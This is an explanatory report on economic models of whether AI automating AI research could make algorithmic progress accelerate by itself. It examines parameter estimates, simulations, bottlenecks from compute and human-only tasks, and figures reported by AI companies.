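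In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of labour and compute among the data they hoped AI companies would provide. Recent tests of AI agents offer some indirect evidence. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated attempts at a task by the same agent and model, across 312 runs. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't prove that extra compute caused the better scores, since an agent may keep going because its search is already succeeding.

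In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model. Agents that used more chip time did not tend to produce models that people rated more highly (the correlation was −0.21). One agent used only 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Because the agents differed in ability, this may show only that skill mattered more than compute.

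Budgets would be easier to randomise for AI agents than for people. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which the experimenter varies only the agent's total budget, and the agent divides it between generating data, training and evaluation. METR (2026), which tests AI systems' abilities, has proposed measuring how well agents solve optimisation problems at different levels of spending, including spending on experiment compute. Varying only total spending would measure the combined return to labour and compute, but estimating σ requires varying the two separately.

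## Would progress speed up by itself if AI did all the research?

Suppose AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers, while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If algorithmic efficiency then doubled, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would rise in proportion to A, so E in the production function becomes k · A, where the constant k depends on the number of chips:

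growth rate of A = θ · (k · A)^λ · A^(−β) = θ · k^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, because each gain in efficiency speeds up research more than harder-to-find ideas slow it down. Since r is λ/β, this happens when r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero. An r above 1 is therefore the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress.

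Eth and Davidson's Forethought report illustrates the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles. If λ is 1, r is 0.63 in this example.

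If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is 1.71 and the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Continued forever, this series would make efficiency infinite after eight months. The general formula, starting from a growth rate g₀, is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t)

When λ is below β, the formula has the same form as the one for a hiring freeze, with β − λ in place of β. The growing AI workforce then slows the decline in growth but doesn't prevent it.

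### Other versions of the condition

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the equation as dA/dt = k · A^r, where r is 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Progress accelerates when either quantity exceeds 1, and the two conditions are equivalent, but the values differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 while Ord's r is 1.25.

Whitfill and Wu use φ instead of β and include experiment compute. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling when the stock of chips is fixed, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. This requires φ above 1, which means a negative β. If σ is 1, r multiplied by the labour share has to exceed 1, so with a labour share of 0.5, for example, r has to exceed 2. But if better algorithms also proportionally reduce the compute each experiment needs, both inputs rise with A, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1,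 whatever the value of σ.

The derivation includes only gains in efficiency, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Most estimates of r are also based on training efficiency, but inference efficiency is what matters here. In a Forethought report, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises inference efficiency two- to fourfold. If inference efficiency only doubles with each fourfold gain, the number of AI researchers rises with the square root of training efficiency, and an r based on training efficiency has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up by itself.

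Davidson and Houlden put r at roughly 1 to 2 when they count only inference efficiency. Applying the two corrections for fixed hardware that they use in their main estimate would lower this range to between 0.4 and 0.8. On their figures, then, sustained acceleration probably requires AI systems to become more capable as well as more efficient to run.

### The initial jump

Progress could become much faster even if it never accelerated by itself. If full automation multiplies the number of effective researchers by N, the rate of progress immediately rises by a factor of N^λ. A thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress 1,000-fold if λ is 1, 178-fold if λ is 0.75 and 32-fold if λ is 0.5.

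*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, includes a rough estimate of how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. AI systems generate about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, which Chan and his co-authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two numbers gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, and that none is used to serve customers.

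Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI systems to automate research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million systems would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, although later gains in efficiency would increase their output.

A large jump in the speed of progress can matter for years even if r is below 1. Suppose A doubled every year before automation, automation makes progress ten times as fast, λ is 1 and r is 0.8. The growth rate starts to fall at once, but takes more than five years to return to its old level. By then A has risen 10,000-fold, compared with 37-fold if it had kept doubling every year.

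### How quickly progress accelerates

The exponent λ − β equals λ · (1 − 1/r), so r determines whether progress accelerates, and both r and λ affect how fast it accelerates. The table uses an r of 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. It assumes that A doubled every year before automation and that the number of effective researchers then rises 100-fold.

| λ | β | Initial speed-up | Rise in A needed for a further tenfold speed-up | Time needed |
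|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 100-fold | 70,000-fold | 23 days |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 32-fold | 2.9 million-fold | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 10-fold | 5 billion-fold (10^9.7) | 15 months |

A lower λ delays acceleration because the initial jump is smaller and each later doubling of A adds less speed. With λ at 0.5, A would have to rise by almost ten orders of magnitude for progress to become ten times faster, and software might reach its limits first. Forecasters who agree that r is 1.26 can therefore still disagree about whether that acceleration would take weeks or more than a year, or happen at all.

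### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress from the moment AI can do all AI research, with a fixed stock of chips and no pauses for safety checks. They repeatedly drew four parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting value of r, including the labour share | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
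| Tenfold efficiency gains left before the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ multiplied by the labour share | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Because their r already includes the labour share, the dividing line is still 1. As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily to zero.

One estimate of the initial speed-up is based on replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and a labour share of 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold, because λ doesn't apply to faster thinking. The combined effect is about 15-fold.

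Davidson and Houlden also used a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up of software progress on average when they were asked directly about the overall effect, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of gains separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

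The simulation gives a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten do. A year of AI progress means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from more computing power. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress, so with a fixed stock of chips, software has to improve twice as much as it recently has in a year to produce a year of progress.

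The last column of the next table shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would produce if progress continued at its initial pace.

| Outcome | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant initial pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
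| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are thus almost the same as they would be without feedback. They mostly reflect the assumed initial jump, presumably because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. The feedback matters much more for short bursts of very fast progress.

The median parameters give a similar result. r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after software has gone through only a sixth of the doublings possible before it reaches its limits. By then, progress is at most about a third faster than it was just after the initial jump.

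In a second version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r to 1.7 and started further from the limits in this version, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation itself makes progress faster.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half?

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks appeared. Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors, and the values of r come from Ho and Whitfill, so the calculation isn't an independent estimate of the parameters.

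The supplement to the paper uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start.

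A λ above 1 means that researchers become more productive as more of them work at the same time. With a λ of 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect, and most economic estimates of λ are far below 1. Ho and Whitfill's method also provides much less information about λ than about r. The next table varies λ while keeping r at about 1.39, the ratio of 1.40 to 1.01.

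| λ | Rise in A needed for a tenfold speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 15 million-fold | 44 months |

The year-and-a-half figure also depends on the average r. With λ at 1, it would be 14 months if r were 1.9 and about three years if r were 1.2. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, and progress would not accelerate if r were that low.

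Another assumption makes the calculation too cautious by leaving out the initial jump in speed. A first doubling time of four and a half months is roughly the current pace, although the paper forecasts a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. If automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the 17 months would shrink to about two. The size of the initial jump therefore affects the forecast more than any plausible correction to λ.

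### How much more efficient can software become?

Acceleration has to end eventually, because there is a limit to what any algorithm can do with a given amount of computing power. Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a lifetime of human learning is equivalent to about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28. Software would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning. Their estimates of this factor range from 100 to a million.

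They think software could go well beyond the brain's efficiency. A brain has around 10^14 connections but, by their rough count, receives only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. If the rules for training language models applied to brains, a smaller network with far more data could learn as much with a tiny fraction of the computation. Better learning material might help too, and software avoids some physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain. They multiplied their guesses for such gains and got up to 14 further factors of ten, then lowered this to 10 factors because some gains may overlap.

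These estimates are highly speculative. By comparison, the retraining experiments found less than a 10,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a lot of room for improvement. In their faster scenario, algorithms become a billion times as efficient in ten years with a software feedback loop, compared with a thousand times without it.

How long progress accelerates also depends on how r falls on the way to the limits. Davidson and Houlden assume a steady decline but acknowledge that this could be wrong in either direction. Progress could accelerate for much longer if r stayed at 1.2 until shortly before the limits, or it might stop accelerating almost immediately if r fell quickly at first.

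Ord adds that progress could stop well below the theoretical limits. For example, the best possible neural network might be far less efficient than the best possible algorithm, and AI systems might lack the training data to learn some skills.

### The time needed to train a successor

In the equation, each improvement immediately produces more or better AI researchers. In practice, a company may have to train a new model before it benefits from an improvement. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. In their calculation, A doubles every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast, so a three-month run would be out of date long before it finished.

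Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish a run in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Some improvements, such as better instructions for the model or better software around it, also require little or no retraining.

In another version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assumed that training time has to halve whenever software progress becomes twice as fast. Each halving requires one extra doubling of efficiency. The results hardly changed, but the simulation set no minimum length for a training run.

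Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time, and shows why it matters whether this time has a minimum. If it can't fall below one month, for example, at most twelve rounds of improvement fit into a year, so A can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. It could do so only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would take two years in total.

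Ord doubts that anyone who uses these models expects A to actually become infinite. The minimum generation time still affects how long progress can keep accelerating. He considers it plausible that once the generation time stops falling, each round improves A by the same percentage. Growth would then settle at a new, much faster exponential rate before software reached its limits.

Early measurements would not be enough to distinguish these outcomes. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, progress would clearly be accelerating. But if monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would never become infinite.

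### Extrapolating to a thousand times more research

Estimates of λ and β come from gradual changes in research effort, but automation might quickly multiply effort a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth rates of a few percent a year.

With the logarithmic formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, an N-fold rise in researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 1 + 0.75 · ln N. For a thousandfold rise, the factor is 6.2 instead of 178.

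The difference is even greater for later acceleration. Under the logarithmic formula, the effective value of λ is 0.75/(1 + 0.75 · ln N), which falls from 0.75 to 0.12 as the workforce N grows a thousandfold. If β is 0.6, r starts at 1.25 but drops below 1 once the workforce has grown by 40%. Even if β is 0.25, the value implied by Davidson and Houlden's medians, r drops below 1 after the workforce has grown 14-fold. Progress would still get a sizeable initial boost but would then slow down.

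No available data show which formula is right for such large increases.

### The sceptics' case

Davidson and Houlden report that Matthew Barnett and chess-study co-author Ege Erdil doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, progress would have little time to accelerate. If λ is 1, a tenfold rise in A makes progress 1.6 times as fast when r is 1.26 and 3.2 times as fast when r is 2.

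Epoch AI argues, in a passage Davidson quotes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that software progress can accelerate only until a lack of compute for experiments holds it back. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is about 0.83, even an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast.

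The 30-fold limit also depends on how scarce researchers are initially. It assumes that labour and experiment compute start with roughly equal shares. With the same σ, the limit is about 4-fold if compute's share is 75% and about 1,000-fold if it is 25%. For a company with today's chips but only one researcher, equal shares would imply that unlimited staff could speed up progress only about 30-fold. However, a real company with thousands of researchers probably progresses much more than 30 times as fast as the one-researcher company would.

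Even if software progress could speed up at most 30-fold, a year of progress at the old pace could take only 12 days. Limited compute therefore doesn't rule out a large initial jump, even if it rules out lasting acceleration. The limit would rise if companies kept adding chips, but Davidson and Houlden's simulation excludes added chips.

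## What if AI does only part of the research?

AI systems currently do some research tasks well and others badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models partial automation by dividing work into many tasks. Machines can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. If every task is essential, the ones that improve most slowly limit total output.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 for writing code and 50 for choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, and the team finishes 1.8 times as many projects a year. Even instant coding would only double its output. Economists call it a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, when some tasks get cheaper and the others take up a growing share of the total cost. In this example, choosing experiments and interpreting results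 rises from 50% of the team's time to 91%.

The limit is looser if tasks can partly replace each other. A team with cheap code could test every option instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The elasticity of substitution σ again measures how easily this works, but now between tasks rather than between researchers and chips. If people still have to do a share h of the tasks and AI can do unlimited amounts of the rest, research effort can rise by a factor of at most

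(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

When AI can do half the tasks, this limit is 2 if σ is 0 and 4 if σ is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to algorithms. Making one part of training cheaper doesn't lower the cost of the other parts. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could then come in spurts that end when the neglected part accounts for most of the cost, or when the improved part reaches a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

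### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli uses the task model to ask when AI progress could keep accelerating if the human staff and the stock of chips stayed fixed. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per chip on those tasks. Doing an automated task better also counts as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and quantity can substitute for each other within a task.

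The table shows research effort under his formula, with his baseline σ of 0.61, as a multiple of what the staff would achieve without AI. AI labour is the amount of research work the chips can supply.

| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
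| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold. If AI labour only equals the human staff, automating more tasks doesn't help, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Total effort cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour.

Sustained acceleration therefore requires two conditions. Let A stand for inference efficiency, so that doubling A doubles AI labour, and let μ (mu) be the percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks from a 1% rise in A. The limit set by human tasks then rises by μ/(1−σ) percent. Ideas also get harder to find, so research effort has to rise by more than β/λ percent, or 1/r, for growth to speed up. This gives

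efficiency: r > 1

capability: r · μ/(1−σ) > 1

The first condition is the same as for full automation. The second requires the share of work that only humans can do to shrink fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. In the long run, the smaller of the two ratios determines whether progress accelerates.

Full automation never happens in this model, because the human-only share approaches zero without reaching it. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share shrinks fast enough. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the human-only share halves each time A doubles, the limit on research effort quadruples each time.

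### From time horizons to an automated share

There is no public list of AI research tasks and who can do them, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The human-only share is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon.

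He estimates how working hours are spread over short and long tasks from human completion times for 96 of METR's test tasks. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. Above that length, he fits a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.31, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Extending the horizon from four hours to eight would thus lower the share of work that only humans can do from 74% to 30%, and a 16-hour horizon would lower it to 12%.

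METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to better software. He again puts the growth of research effort at 0.86 log points a year. The capability ratio is then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. The numerator is the rate at which better software shrinks the human-only share.

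The capability ratio of 3.45 depends on an exponent of 1.31, which Tadepalli estimates from only 15 tasks that take between four and 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour instead lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the ratio to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 while keeping the original exponent also gives a ratio of about 1.4. With both changes, the ratio falls below 1, to 0.5.

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context. METR chose them to test AI systems rather than to represent how AI researchers spend their time. A model could therefore complete increasingly long test tasks without automating real research to the same extent.

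### How often both conditions hold

Both conditions hold at Tadepalli's baseline values, but the efficiency ratio is only 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, he drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
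| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence on past AI development, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different percentage, even without new evidence about AI. For example, the median capability ratio in the simulation is 2.0 rather than 3.45, largely because his ranges for σ and the exponent extend much further below the baseline values than above them.

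Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of draws. The two conditions never held together in draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates, but they did in 85% of draws from the fastest fifth. He concludes that a government trying to slow AI progress should limit efficiency gains before capability gains. At his baseline, lowering the efficiency ratio by 6% would be enough to prevent sustained acceleration.

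The model leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any person could. It treats such judgement only as higher efficiency on one task, although in practice it might make all the other research more productive.

### How much does each better model have to add?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating the automated share. They ask instead how much a more capable model raises research effort, and whether the extra effort is enough to produce the next improvement. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

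r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per log point of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they compared models trained with different amounts of computing power. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much computing power (one log point more) score about 6.5 ECI points higher, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

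Each ECI point therefore has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point.

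If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, models gain 1.10 × 6.5 = 7.1 ECI points a year. In the past, research effort had to grow by 1.10 log points a year to achieve this. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, better models would have to supply all of that growth. With each ECI point raising research effort by 9%, or 0.087 log points, they would supply only 0.62 log points a year, a little over half of what is needed.

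The 15% threshold is 0.154 log points, or 17% in ordinary percentages. The difference is small for one point but compounds over many. To meet the condition over 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive, not four times.

### Testing the weak inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the product of the three elasticities.

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point, log points | Product |
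|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is 40% of research effort | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| Productivity doubles over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 | 0.173, over the last 4 points | 1.13 |
| r is 1.89 instead of 1 | 0.087 | 1.06 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate because it is self-reported. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would cover only engineering work, while research effort also includes computing power for experiments. The calculation also combines the fourfold figure, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, with the 16 points from a different model, Opus 4.8.

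But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If early models barely helped and the latest ones helped a lot, the current gain per point could already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. The relevant number is therefore the gain from the most recent models. A company could measure it by randomly giving some teams the newest model and others an older one.

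The value of r matters just as much. The 1.89 in the table is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, and Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year would raise r to 2.1. But tenfold progress doesn't fit the rest of the calculation well. Together with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, it would add about 25 ECI points a year at 6.5 points per log point, while Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. If algorithms did improve tenfold a year, each log point of efficiency was probably worth fewer ECI points, so the product would rise by less than r.

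The figure of 6.5 also depends on better algorithms being as useful as more training compute, whatever the size of the training run. The retraining experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that many algorithms help mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities stop improving once there is too little computing power to benefit from better algorithms. They also suggest a more optimistic explanation of these results, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing.

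Another way to estimate the gain per point is to multiply the value of one ECI point, measured in extra copies of a model, by the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers. Earlier estimates imply that one point is worth as much as 15–30% more copies. To reach a gain of 0.154 per point, the spending share would have to be at least 51% if a point is worth 30% more copies, and over 100%, which is impossible, if it is worth 15%. These figures suggest that with r at 1, acceleration would require spending a large part of the research budget on running AI researchers. Companies have published almost no data on this share.

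### Feedback from hardware and the wider economy

Both calculations leave out the possibility that better AI leads to better or more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that benefit from each other's discoveries. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

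Suppose improving software by 1% raises the amount of software progress per year by 0.8% and the amount of hardware progress per year by 0.2%. Improving hardware by 1% raises hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither sector would accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement raises its own progress by less than 1%. Software falls short of 1% by 0.2 and hardware by 0.3, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.06. The effects of each sector on the other multiply to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. This is larger than 0.06, so the two sectors accelerate together.

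With more sectors, all these effects form a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

The economic loop could matter even for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the software loop has a strength of 0.56, which leaves a gap of 0.44. Their version of the condition with economic feedback implies that buying more training chips could fill this gap if each ECI point raised the company's revenue by about 7% and its investment in chips rose in proportion. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so a 7% gain per point may be achievable. But revenue also grows for other reasons, and companies cannot get new chips as quickly as they can change software. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their main calculation partly because they expect it to be slower.

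Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, growth in the model became infinite (a singularity) within six years. This suggests that a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once software research no longer needs people. But the simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, so it doesn't show how soon partial automation would lead to full automation.

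### Weak links

Using a similar task model, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate much more slowly. They estimate that automation produced most past productivity growth, yet decades of automation did not make growth explode. They argue that "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do, will also limit the effect of AI. Human labour improves slowly, so the economy can't grow much faster until machines take over most of these tasks too.

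Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter but find that they do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is largely about the pace of automation. If σ is 0.5 and the human-only share of tasks halves every year, the limit on output quadruples every year. If the share shrinks by only 5% a year, the limit rises by about 11% a year. Past automation in the economy may be a poor guide to the pace in AI research, where companies can deploy a new model across all their projects within weeks. But some research tasks may take much longer to automate than coding did.

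Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more sceptical. They used data on the American economy to simulate three ways AI could help produce ideas. In the simplest, AI makes human researchers more productive, and growth can explode only if the population grows. In all three, they found that explosive growth required specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. However, they treated artificial general intelligence as science fiction, so their conclusion is weak evidence about AI systems that could replace researchers in most tasks.

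### What AI companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of automation in AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude had automated each one. The share of work that Claude led, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

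These two findings are compatible because the share of work automated and the speed-up in research are different measures. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads no longer takes any staff time. If all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, the staff can complete 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much research. With λ at 0.75, progress becomes only 1.25 times as fast. Even with a σ of 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, progress would be at most 1.8 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, since people still spend time supervising Claude and correcting its mistakes.

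The automated share also depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose coding took half of a team's time and AI now does all of it. The team can spend twice as much time on its other tasks, so research output doubles. The automated share is 50% if the weights follow staff time before automation, but zero if they follow current staff time, because the team no longer spends any time on coding.

Anthropic's figure is much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. In its May 2026 update, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Under the distribution Tadepalli fitted to METR's tasks, a 16-hour horizon means AI can do 88% of the work. Part of the gap arises because a model that completes a task only half the time is not reliable enough to lead real work, and because companies need time to adopt what a model can do.

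Tadepalli's estimate depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks rather than on its level, but the rates differ too. The share of work that Claude does not lead fell at a rate of about 0.6 log points a year, compared with 2.5 in his calculation before he removes the effect of larger training runs. Replacing 2.5 with 0.6 would lower his capability ratio from 3.45 to about 0.8. Six months of data from one company, at the start of a steep rise, are not enough to settle the question, but they make the capability condition look much less secure than his baseline suggests.

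Other company figures show larger gains in parts of the research process. According to Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Engineers estimated that their own productivity had risen fourfold, and the company's overall pace had not doubled in a sustained way. One would expect this pattern if coding has become much faster while other tasks limit the pace of research.

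AI systems are also improving at some of those other tasks. Favaro and Clark compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Company reports on recent models are mixed. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still solve few complex debugging problems.
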